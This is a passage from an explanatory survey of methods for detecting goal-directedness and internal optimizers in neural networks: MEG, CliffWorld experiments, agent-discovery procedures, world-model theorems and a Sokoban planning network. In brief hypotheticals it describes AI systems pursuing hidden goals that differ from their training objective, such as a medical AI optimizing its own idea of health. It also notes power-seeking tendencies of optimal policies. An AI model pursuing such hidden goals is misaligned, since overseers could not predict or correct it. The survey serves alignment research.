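If the mouse always moves toward the cheese, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0. The score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that moves away from the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19, because a negative β predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistently missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than consistently finding it. They add that anyone who disagrees can give such systems a negative score.

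#### Changing the units and removing the influence

Utilities have no natural unit, so a mouse should get the same score whether cheese is worth 1 or 2. Simpler methods give different scores. For example, if we fixed β at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the average log probability for the mouse that always finds the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, as if the mouse had become more goal-directed. MEG avoids this by fitting β. When the utilities double, the fitted β halves, so the predictions stay the same.

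A system also scores 0 for any goal that it cannot affect. A rooster may crow at every dawn, but the sun rises whatever the rooster does. All the rooster's possible policies do equally well at making the sun rise, and the most random of them picks actions purely by chance, so the goal predicts the rooster's behaviour no better than chance.

The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and the number of options in each. For ten choices between two actions, the maximum is 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random, and a longer task can provide more of it, so raw scores from tasks of different sizes are not directly comparable.

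### Computing MEG

Most real tasks involve a series of decisions. The algorithms for MEG apply to Markov decision processes, a standard model of such tasks in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The first algorithm is for cases where we already have a goal in mind.

1. Choose a starting value of β.
2. Work backward from the last decision, giving each action a value that includes both its immediate utility and the value of the choices that follow.
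3. Use these values to calculate how an agent with this β would behave, and its average utility.
4. Increase β if the real system gets a higher average utility than this model agent, and decrease it if the real system gets less.
5. Repeat until the two averages match, then calculate the score.

For the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, the average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At β = 0, the modelled mouse finds the cheese half the time and averages 0, so the algorithm raises β. At β = ln 2, the modelled mouse also averages 0.6, so the algorithm stops. There is only one peak, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a worse value of β.

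The second algorithm is for cases where we don't know the goal. It starts with a family of possible utility functions, such as those represented by a neural network that maps states to utilities. It then adjusts the network's weights and β to predict the system's choices as well as possible. This search may miss the best utility function, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score. The mouse example is simple enough to check by hand. Because the scale of utility doesn't matter, the mouse can only want the cheese, want to avoid it, or not care.

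Both algorithms work without a causal diagram, but they have to run different policies in the environment, so a record of past behaviour is not enough.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through certain intermediate states, its goal-directedness score is at least as high for those states as for the outcome. A system with a goal for next week will therefore also appear goal-directed about tomorrow, so a tester doesn't have to look arbitrarily far into the future to find evidence of goal-directedness.

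### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried both algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without falling off a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one extra square up. It gets a reward of +10 for the goal, −10 for the cliff and −1 for any other square.

The first experiment mixed random moves into a good policy. With 10% random moves, the policy's goal-directedness score was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the second algorithm found. With 50% random moves, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90% both were below 0.1. A measure of goal-directedness should fall as behaviour becomes more random, as both scores did here.

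The difference between 2.4 and 26.1 probably comes from the cliff. The first algorithm searches for a model agent with the same average reward as the policy. A few random moves beside a cliff greatly reduce the reward, so the algorithm matches the policy to an agent much less competent than the policy is.

In the second experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, making it easier to reach, and scored the optimal policy at each size.

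| Length of the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG with the goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward generally fell as the goal covered more squares, because more policies can reach a large goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a policy is trying to. The second algorithm's score stayed high because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the true reward did. An algorithm for finding mistaken objectives would also have to find a utility function that predicts behaviour better than the true reward does, though in this case the narrower goal was just the easiest way to satisfy the wider one.

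The second algorithm scored lower than the first when there was a single goal square. The utility network could presumably have represented the true reward, so the search seems to have got stuck.

### Where MEG can mislead

MEG depends heavily on which variables the tester chooses. If the goal can include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. MEG avoids this bottle-cap problem only if the tester leaves those actions out of the goal. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very informative to score a language model on the text it outputs. But if a system pursues something the tester did not think to measure, its score will be misleadingly low.

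MEG scores also depend on the situations a system encounters. In the training mazes with green exits, "reach the exit" and "reach something green" predict the same moves, so they get the same score. Their scores could differ only if the test included mazes where the exit is another colour. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that intervening on the environment may help, as in a causal test by Kenton and colleagues that checks whether a system adapts when the consequences of its actions change.

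The third limit is the amount of computation required. CliffWorld has only 40 squares, and the experiments ran on a laptop, but the calculation may be intractable for systems with many variables. MacDermott and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make broader objections. One involves a mouse in a grid without any cheese, where every policy is equally good at finding cheese and random wandering is therefore optimal. They acknowledge that MEG gives this mouse a score of 0, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available here, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. This objection seems weak, because if no behaviour could reveal a wish for cheese, every behaviour should score 0.

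Their point about granularity is stronger. A tennis player might want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. Someone has to list the possible goals before comparing them, and the list has no obvious end.

They also describe two mice competing for one piece of cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. Known methods for solving such problems become exponentially slower as the number of possible decisions grows. This matters for AI agents that work in groups or with people.

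Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, because it only shows how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues already accept part of this, since they follow Dennett and treat the score as evidence relative to chosen variables. But whether a network runs a search is a fact about the network. If goal-directedness depends on the observer's choice of model, then whether a network is goal-directed and whether it runs a search can have different answers.

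### Comparing optimized and random policies

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) look for a measure that is easier to compute. They ask whether a policy looks more like the result of optimizing for some reward or like a random set of choices, and consider three ways of generating policies.

- **Random policy:** choose an action at random for every state.
- **Random reward:** give every state or transition a random reward, then find a policy that is optimal or nearly so.
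- **Sparse reward:** do the same, but give almost all states or transitions a reward near zero, so that a good policy has to aim for a few distant ones.

Their basic measure is a ratio of two probabilities:

G(policy) = P(policy | random reward) ÷ P(policy | random policy)

In a world with only four possible policies, choosing at random produces each one 25% of the time. If one of them is optimal for half of all random rewards, its score is 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2. Other versions of the ratio replace one of these methods with sparse rewards. For example, dividing the probability under sparse rewards by the probability under random rewards favours policies that pursue a few distant rewards.

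Checking every possible reward function would take far too long, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier. They generate equal numbers of policies by two methods and train the classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from the first method, then G = p ÷ (1 − p). In the four-policy world, a perfect classifier would output p = 2/3, which again gives a score of 2.

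They first tested this on 10,000 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. They computed an optimal policy for half of the problems and a random one for the other half. The most useful clue for telling the two apart was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever, followed by how many other states were within reach along its path. Optimal policies tended to keep moving and to keep more states within reach, which agrees with earlier theoretical work on why optimal policies often seek power.

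The method worked less well on harder versions of the task. The classifiers could not reliably separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for random rewards. In decision problems with less structure, the optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so a classifier had little to detect.

Xu and Rivera then used Taxi, a simple game about picking up and delivering a passenger. Their classifiers learned to separate the training policies. But when the researchers later changed 70 to 80 actions in some good taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers' ratings stayed about the same. They concluded that the classifiers were measuring something other than goal-directedness, such as how often a policy stays in one place.

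#### The test on LLaMA-2-7B

For language models, Xu and Rivera used two ways of fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-2-7B in place of sparse and random rewards. In dense training, the model learned from its errors on every token of a maths solution, while sparse training used only one randomly chosen token per solution. They then trained a classifier to identify from a model's activations which kind of training it had received.

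The classifier also correctly ranked models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. It gave the highest ratings to models that had learned from one token per solution, lower ratings to those that had learned from ten, and the lowest to densely trained models. In a preliminary test, it labelled a model trained on human preferences as sparse about 66% of the time.

This shows that sparse and dense training leave different traces in the activations, and that these traces carry over to a second dataset. It does not show that sparsely trained models have goals, since learning from one token of a maths solution instead of every token has no obvious connection with pursuing an outcome. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no independent way to check which models are goal-directed, and that the classifier may have picked up side effects of fine-tuning.

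### Other measures

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, offers a different solution to the bottle-cap problem in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Kosoy's measure rests on Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. For a policy π, the score is

maximum over goals and beliefs of [K(simplest policy that does at least as well as π) − K(goal and beliefs)]

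A policy scores highly when a short description of a goal accounts for behaviour that would otherwise need a long description. If the simplest policy that does as well at the goal takes 10,000 bits to describe, and the goal and beliefs take 500, the difference is 9,500 bits. The goal of "behaving exactly like a bottle cap" takes about as many bits to describe as the behaviour, so the difference is close to 0 and inventing this goal does not raise the bottle cap's score.

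The measure is only a theoretical tool so far, because no program can calculate K exactly in general. K also ignores running time, so a perfect chess player might get a low score. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every line to the end is not much longer than the rules of chess, though it would take impossibly long to run. Kosoy expects to revise the definition to deal with limited computing power, and lists many of its basic properties as open questions.

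#### Separating effort from ability

A low MEG score can mean that a system lacks the goal or that it lacks the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

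One study gave language models tasks with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block's height contained a random error, but the model could measure each block as often as it liked. The researchers separately tested how well each model could estimate the height of a single block, and used the result to calculate how tall its towers should be. A tower of two randomly chosen blocks averages 15 cm. If a model had the skill to average 17 cm but only averaged 16, it would score (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5 for goal-directedness.

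Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score reflects a fairly stable property.

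This measure covers only the goal in the prompt. If training had given a model a strong preference for short answers, the model might take few measurements to keep its answers short. It would then score low even though it was pursuing its own goal effectively. People looking for an internal optimizer with a mistaken objective want to find this kind of goal.

#### Distance from an ideal agent

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a measure intended specifically for detecting internal optimizers. It describes an ideal agent that combines curiosity (seeking out situations it predicts badly) with empowerment (keeping many options open and having reliable control over the results). Scoring a system involves finding a reward function that would explain its behaviour, converting that function to a standard form, and calculating its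 distance from the ideal agent's reward function. A small distance would indicate an internal optimizer.

Kapelko did not test this method on a trained network. Kapelko argues that large models are likely to become agents during training, but bases this on mathematical estimates of how quickly networks can learn certain functions. The choice of ideal agent is also questionable. A network that takes the shortest route to anything green is an internal optimizer, but it may have no curiosity and no tendency to keep its options open, so it could be far from the ideal and escape detection.

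### The table and the planner

The five hard cases show what goal-based measures do well and what they cannot do.

| Case | Agent or device? | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline | High for room temperature |
| Image classifier | Unclear | High for correct labels |
| Chess table | Probably an agent | High for winning |
| Chess program with tree search | Same as the table, if it makes the same moves | Same as the table, if it makes the same moves |
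| Grandmaster with one second | Probably an agent | High for winning |

The grandmaster is an awkward case for the 2019 definition, but this approach handles it well. MEG gives the player a high score whether or not they calculate, because the wish to win predicts their moves.

The results for the thermostat and the classifier are less encouraging. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. A classifier that always picks the correct label out of 1,000 scores ln 1,000, or about 6.9, for the goal of labelling correctly. That is ten times the mouse's score, though most people would not consider the classifier an agent.

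MEG's main limitation is that it cannot distinguish the chess table from the tree-search program if they make the same move in every position. It uses only the probability of each action in each situation, and these probabilities are the same for both systems, so their scores are too. The agent-or-device calculation, Kosoy's measure and the basic ratio of Xu and Rivera have the same limitation. A better algorithm or more data would not help, because the formulas use nothing that differs between the two systems.

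The Taxi experiments made a similar comparison. Xu and Rivera scored policies that chose actions directly from a table of learned action values and policies that used the same table to guide a tree search. They expected the search policies to score higher, but the two groups scored about the same. The failed check on looping taxis makes it hard to rely much on this result.

A high score shows only that a goal is a good summary of the network's behaviour, not that the network is an internal optimizer. A low score does not rule out an internal optimizer, because the tester may have chosen the wrong variables.

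### Goals defined over hidden states

To include a network's internals in the score, MacDermott and colleagues suggest defining possible goals over its hidden states (its activations) rather than over the outside world. The second algorithm would then look for a utility function of the activations that predicts what the network does.

In the maze example, the tester would no longer have to guess that green is important. The algorithm might find that the network acts to reach situations where a group of activations is high. Researchers could then study those activations and find that they respond to the colour green. This would help with the problem of choosing variables, because the candidate goals would come from the network's own representation of its surroundings.

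If the activations contain all the information in the input, a flexible enough utility function could express any goal over the outside world in terms of activations, and the score would be the same as before. To get a different result, researchers would have to allow only simple functions, such as a weighted sum of activations. Two networks with identical behaviour could then get different scores, because a goal that is simple in one network's activations may be complicated in the other's. Researchers would also have to leave out activations that merely record the chosen action, or every deterministic network would get the maximum score again.

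As with patching and steering, even a successful version of this proposal would not prove that a network searches. A network that heads toward the cheese by a simple rule and one that compares whole routes could both have an activation that rises as the cheese gets closer, and could get the same score. The proposal is more promising for identifying a network's goal than for finding out how the network pursues it.

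No one appears to have published an attempt to compute MEG over hidden states. Related work, such as the grid-world study by Arghal and colleagues, combines behavioural tests with separate probes of the activations.

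## Response to changed consequences, and what behaviour proves about structure

MEG depends only on what a system does, so it cannot distinguish the chess table from a chess program that makes the same moves. A tester could instead change what the moves do. If bishops moved like knights, the table would be useless, but a program that received the new rules could work out new moves.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if its customers cared more about cost and it knew this. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent, even if its effect on the water is optimal.

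### The mouse on the ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30.

An ordinary causal graph of this situation has three variables, choice → position → cheese. For each one, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable that describes how the original variable depends on its causes.

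| Variable | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| The mouse's choice | The mouse's decision rule |
| The mouse's position | How often the ice reverses a move |
| Whether the mouse gets the cheese | How often the cheese is on the right |

Pushing the mouse left in a single trial changes its position without changing any mechanism. Making the ice more slippery in every trial does change a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about this and adapt. The detection procedure uses both kinds of intervention.

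1. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, and change one of the two. If the other responds, draw an arrow to it. Do this for every pair, including the mechanisms.
2. For each arrow from one mechanism to another, test whether the response survives when the first mechanism's variable no longer affects anything else. Then test whether it disappears when the second mechanism's variable no longer affects anything. If both are true, mark the arrow as terminal.
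3. Wherever there is a terminal arrow, label the variable at its start a utility, meaning something valued for its own sake, and the variable at its end a decision. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

If the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, the mouse learns to go left, so there is an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule. The mouse also learns to go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice reverses three quarters of the mouse's moves, so there is an arrow from the ice mechanism too.

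The second step separates the two by cutting each variable's effects. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means of getting the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this graph, so there is nothing to cut. If the mouse's choice no longer moves it, the mouse stops adapting to where the cheese is. The arrow from the cheese mechanism is therefore terminal, and the procedure correctly labels the choice as a decision and the cheese as a utility.

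Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under certain assumptions. The most demanding are that agents always choose the best available rule and that testers can alter every mechanism in a way the agents can learn about.

#### What the procedure leaves to the tester

The procedure assigns the labels "decision" and "utility", but the tester has to choose the variables and specify which are mechanisms. If the tester leaves out the cheese, the procedure reports that the mouse values its position. If the tester leaves out a decision, the procedure may label that decision's effects as decisions.

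The choice of variables also affects how many agents the procedure finds. In an actor-critic system, one component picks actions and another predicts how much reward they will bring. With a detailed set of variables, the procedure finds two agents, an actor that optimizes for high predictions and a critic that optimizes for accurate ones, but with a coarser set it finds one agent that optimizes for reward. The procedure makes mistakes when its assumptions fail. For example, it merges a human and a robot into a single agent if they have the same utility.

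The definition gives a yes-or-no result. One change that alters the decision rule is enough for an arrow, so a mouse that adapts to a single change can get the same label as one that adapts to hundreds. This makes the definition less useful than MEG for comparing systems by degree. Kenton and colleagues worked through their examples on paper and did not test a trained network.

### Retraining or fixed weights

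If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on whenever the room is cold. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent under this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They likewise count the process that trains a network by reward as an agent, but generally not the trained network, whose weights no longer change.

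Anyone looking for an internal optimizer has to distinguish these two kinds of adaptation, because adaptation through retraining is evidence about the base optimizer, not about the network. If we swap the left and right controls in the maze and retrain the networks, the wall-follower and both route-finders can all learn to press the opposite buttons. Even a lookup table would adapt if the training procedure rewrote its entries.

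Suppose we freeze the weights, swap the controls, and show the network the effects of a few moves. If it then takes efficient routes, something inside it must be turning information about consequences into new actions, as a search would. The evidence is strongest if training never included swapped controls, because otherwise the network may have learned two sets of rules and when to switch between them.

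The test can also miss an optimizer. A route-finder whose weights contain a fixed model of the controls would keep searching after the swap, but its model would be wrong, so it would walk into walls.

| Case | Adapts as it stands? | Adapts together with the process that made it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes |
| Image classifier | No | Yes |
| Chess table | No | Yes |
| Chess program with tree search | Only if it receives the new rules | Yes |
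| Grandmaster with one second | Yes, if told the new rules beforehand | Yes |

If the definition includes the creation process, everything on the list counts as an agent. The image classifier qualifies because training it on swapped labels would make it swap its answers. Without the creation process, the chess program still counts as an agent but the table doesn't. The grandmaster also counts, because people can be told about a change, although the grandmaster might play the first few one-second moves out of habit.

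### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like parts?

A table with separate entries for every possible set of rules would pass the test without changing. This kind of example is central to the agent structure problem, which asks whether a system that behaves like an agent must be built like one. The wiki article *Agent structure problem* traces the question in its current form to a 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. It describes the answer "probably yes" as a pre-formal conjecture, meaning nobody has yet stated it precisely enough to prove.

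According to a related article, *Behavior versus structure*, what behaviour proves about structure matters because agent-like behaviour on some inputs may not carry over to others, whereas agent structure does. Hubinger and colleagues worried about search for much the same reason.

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Alex Altair proposes that agent structure has three parts. A world model represents how the environment works, a planning module proposes actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes, and a representation of values determines which outcome is best. This resembles the 2019 definition of an optimizer, with an explicit world model added.

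If we ran a large class of policies in many environments and discarded those that did badly, how much agent structure would the remaining policies need? The environments need to be varied, because if they were all mazes without loops, a policy could always succeed by following the left-hand wall.

#### The lookup table and the limit on size

A lookup table could match the performance of any successful policy by listing every possible sequence of observations and the action the policy would take next, yet it would have no world model, planning module or values. Altair responds by limiting the length of a policy's description. With two possible observations at each step, a table needs 2³⁰ rows, or about a billion, for the 30-step sequences alone. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* adds that even the most efficient encoding of a table grows with the number of entries. A much shorter policy that performs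 as well must be exploiting some regularity, and the hope is that this requires agent structure.

If the limit is too tight, no policy performs well, so it has to leave room for at least one real agent. Adding environments that the tables have no entries for also excludes them. Another response is that compiling the table may have taken an agent, but for a trained network this only points to the base optimizer.

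The ideal result would be a formula that takes a network's size, running time and performance and gives the minimum amount of agent structure it must have. Altair acknowledges that this is not yet a theorem or even a proper conjecture, because key terms such as "amount of agent structure" are still undefined. Altair would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

A size limit rules out giant tables, but a compact set of heuristics could still pass. Like Kosoy's measure, a size limit also doesn't account for running time. This weakens the argument from size for transformers, which may have room for thousands of rules but too few layers for a long search.

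### A theorem about world models

One possible result Altair lists is that successful policies must contain a model of their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem of this kind under several assumptions. They define a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

- **The environment** has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Every state is reachable from every other, there are at least two actions, and the probabilities of their effects never change.
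- **The agent** takes a goal as an input and responds to each situation without randomness.
- **The goals** are sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences.
- **The agent's competence** has a lower bound. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

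The proof shows how to recover the model by asking the agent to choose between goals. Suppose we ask the agent to try a move that works 75% of the time. It tries the move 100 times, returning to the same place after each attempt, and can aim for either "at most r successes" or "more than r successes". Its actions reveal which goal it has chosen. A perfect agent aims for "more than r" when r is 50 and "at most r" when r is 90. It switches when r is around 75, so we can infer the probability of success from its choices without asking for it directly.

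For an imperfect agent, the switch is less exact. If P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.75 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.20 for goals with 11 sub-goals and 0.065 for goals with 101. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model. For rare events, however, the error can be large compared with the event's very small probability.

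An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action does not need a world model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that no method could recover even part of the model from such an agent's choices.

The extraction method was also tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error in the extracted models still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the whole state or that act randomly, and proves that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

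#### Why a world model is not yet a search or a goal

Richens and colleagues say the theorem proves that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The model is extracted from the agent's choices, not its activations, so the theorem would also apply to a table that listed a good action for every goal and every stage of progress toward it. The table makes no predictions, and the extraction method calculates the probabilities from the table's entries. To show that a network uses a model, researchers have to look inside the network, as they did when they found a partial transition model in one that plays Sokoban.

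A system can also have a world model and use it without searching. A weather simulator predicts the weather but doesn't choose anything. Since the tester supplies every goal in the theorem, the result doesn't show whether a network has a goal of its own. The theorem therefore establishes at most the first of the three parts of agent structure, the world model, and only in the sense that the system contains the information.

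### How far behaviour in training determines later choices

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what observers can predict about an AI's choices in a new environment. They assume that the AI has a world model and chooses whatever the model predicts will work best, that it has correctly learned the effects of its actions in training, and that the observers can see what it is trying to achieve.

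In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that is also related to blood pressure. Doctors consider using it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the disease fit everything that happened in training but make different predictions for these patients.

| What the AI may have learned | Success with A | Success with B |
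|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% |
| Second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose B, and one with the second would choose A. The training data limit the predicted advantage of B over A to between −0.4 and 0.8, out of a full range of −1 to 1. Because the narrower range still includes both negative and positive values, observers cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose. In other cases the limits can be narrow enough to exclude a choice, especially if observers have seen the AI in several environments. If they know that something will change but not how, they cannot exclude any possibility.

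This is compatible with the theorem about world models. That theorem shows how to recover the effects of actions in an environment that stays the same, and Richens and colleagues point out that these effects do not generally determine which variables cause which. Predicting what happens when something holds the patients' blood pressure at a fixed value requires this causal knowledge.

A hidden goal makes prediction even harder. Suppose the AI pursues its own idea of health instead of the measurement that doctors use. If its idea agrees with a healthy measurement at least 90% of the time, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. With no assumption about how the two relate, the range is −1 to 1, and the training data can't be used to predict what the AI will do. Bellot and colleagues connect this case to the 2019 work on inner alignment. Someone who has watched a network solve mazes with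 green exits faces the same problem, because they don't know whether its goal is the exit or the colour.

### Reading internal states as beliefs

Since many internal structures can produce the same behaviour, one alternative is to start with the internals. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask when we can consistently describe a system's internal states as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the true state is hidden and the agent gets only indirect signals about it. They count a system as an agent if we can find a POMDP and a way of translating each internal state into a belief about the hidden state. Under this translation, each new signal must change the belief as Bayes' rule requires, and each action must be the best one given the current belief.

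One example is a machine whose internal state is a number m between 0 and 1. We interpret m as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine takes action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise, so it takes action 2 when m is 0.5. Suppose it then receives signal 1.

- **The machine's own rule** for this situation is m → 9/5 − 72/(5m + 60), which gives 0.648.
- **Bayes' rule** gives the same answer. In the chosen POMDP, the hidden state has a 45% chance of being 1 after this action. Signal 1 appears 90% of the time in state 1 and 40% of the time in state 2. The new probability is therefore (0.45 × 0.9) ÷ (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648.

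Probabilities don't appear explicitly in the machine's arithmetic, but the arithmetic corresponds to them exactly. A system can qualify even if its supposed model of the world is wrong, as long as its beliefs are consistent. This makes the definition useful for studying a network with mistaken beliefs. Unlike the definition in *Discovering Agents*, it doesn't depend on how the system came to exist.

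However, it does not detect search. The machine only compares m with a precomputed threshold, 0.1188, so it resembles the chess table more than the chess program. The goal is also part of the interpretation, and the machine never observes any reward, so the bottle-cap problem returns. For any machine without randomness, we can define the hidden state as the machine's own internal state and reward whichever action it takes there. Under this interpretation, its beliefs update perfectly and its actions are optimal, whatever it does.

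Using the definition on a trained network would be difficult. It requires complete knowledge of how the internal states change, and it covers only exact Bayesian updating, which Biehl and Virgo assume for simplicity, not because they think it realistic. A later paper from the same research programme, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), interprets only external behaviour.

### Can researchers find goals inside a network?

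Rajcic and Søgaard deny that behavioural scores measure goal-directedness objectively, and they are equally sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. Two systems can pursue cheese through completely different internal mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. A mouse might search for cheese while representing only "something yellow", in which case we could not tell from its internals alone that it was after cheese.

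To support the first point, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Both kinds of classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because sorting points into two groups is not a goal in the sense that matters for a route-finder, and goals are especially hard to find in raw weights. Rearranging a network's units along with their connections often leaves what it computes unchanged, so networks that do the same thing can have very different weights. Running the networks on examples from both tasks might have easily told them apart. Probing activations and then intervening on them, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese-seeking mouse, avoids much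 of this difficulty.

The mouse that seeks yellow things is a better objection, but it matters less for safety than it might seem. A researcher who found "something yellow" in the mouse's activations would not know that the mouse usually ends up with cheese, but could predict that it would go for a lemon.

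## Planning: three conditions tested on a Sokoban network

Plans are in one way easier to look for than goals, because researchers can compare a suspected plan with the moves that follow. The most thoroughly studied case is a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a walled grid. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull boxes, so a single push, such as one that leaves a box in a corner, can make the level impossible to solve.

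The network is a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, and each layer stores 32 grids of activations, called channels, that match the layout of the board. A layer updates every square with the same small calculation, which uses only that square and its neighbours. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, called ticks. It keeps its activations from one move to the next, so it can continue earlier computations.

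Training is model-free, which means the network isn't given a model of the game or a search procedure. It learns by trial and error from a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, with a small penalty for each step.

### Extra time and pacing

Showing the network the starting position several times before it may move gives it more ticks to work on the puzzle. Guez and colleagues found that this helps. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on a DRC they had trained themselves. Six of these thinking steps let it solve an extra 4.7% of levels.

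The extra thinking steps helped most on levels with long solutions and on levels where an early push looks good but causes trouble later. On levels that the network solved only with thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when run without them.

The network also seems to have learned to give itself more time. In some levels, it walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin within the first five steps of a level. Adding six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues also replaced 13,702 circles with waits of the same length. In at least 60% of levels, the network then made the same moves as it had after the circle, for at least 30 steps.

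One would expect all this from a planner, but extra ticks might instead let the network compute more elaborate heuristics, much as additional layers would. Taufeeque and colleagues considered search much more likely but could not rule out heuristics that work over several steps.

### Three conditions

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set out what it would take to show that a DRC plans. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and say that an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

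1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence its actions.

Reinforcement learning researchers have usually reserved "planning" for systems with an explicit model of their environment, such as MuZero, a game-playing program that runs a tree search on a learned model. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict consequences somehow, with or without an explicit model.

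Of the five hard cases, only the chess program with tree search clearly meets all three conditions. The thermostat and the image classifier don't form plans, and the chess table lists only the next move. The grandmaster may not plan if a move simply comes to mind, so this definition has the same difficulty with fast, skilled play as the 2019 definition of an optimizer. But it excludes the attention layer that fits a line by gradient descent, because the layer's computation doesn't involve future actions.

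The conditions do not require an explicit objective or specify how many plans an agent must consider. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore distinguish having a plan from searching for one, since a network could form a single plan without comparing it with others.

### Finding the plan

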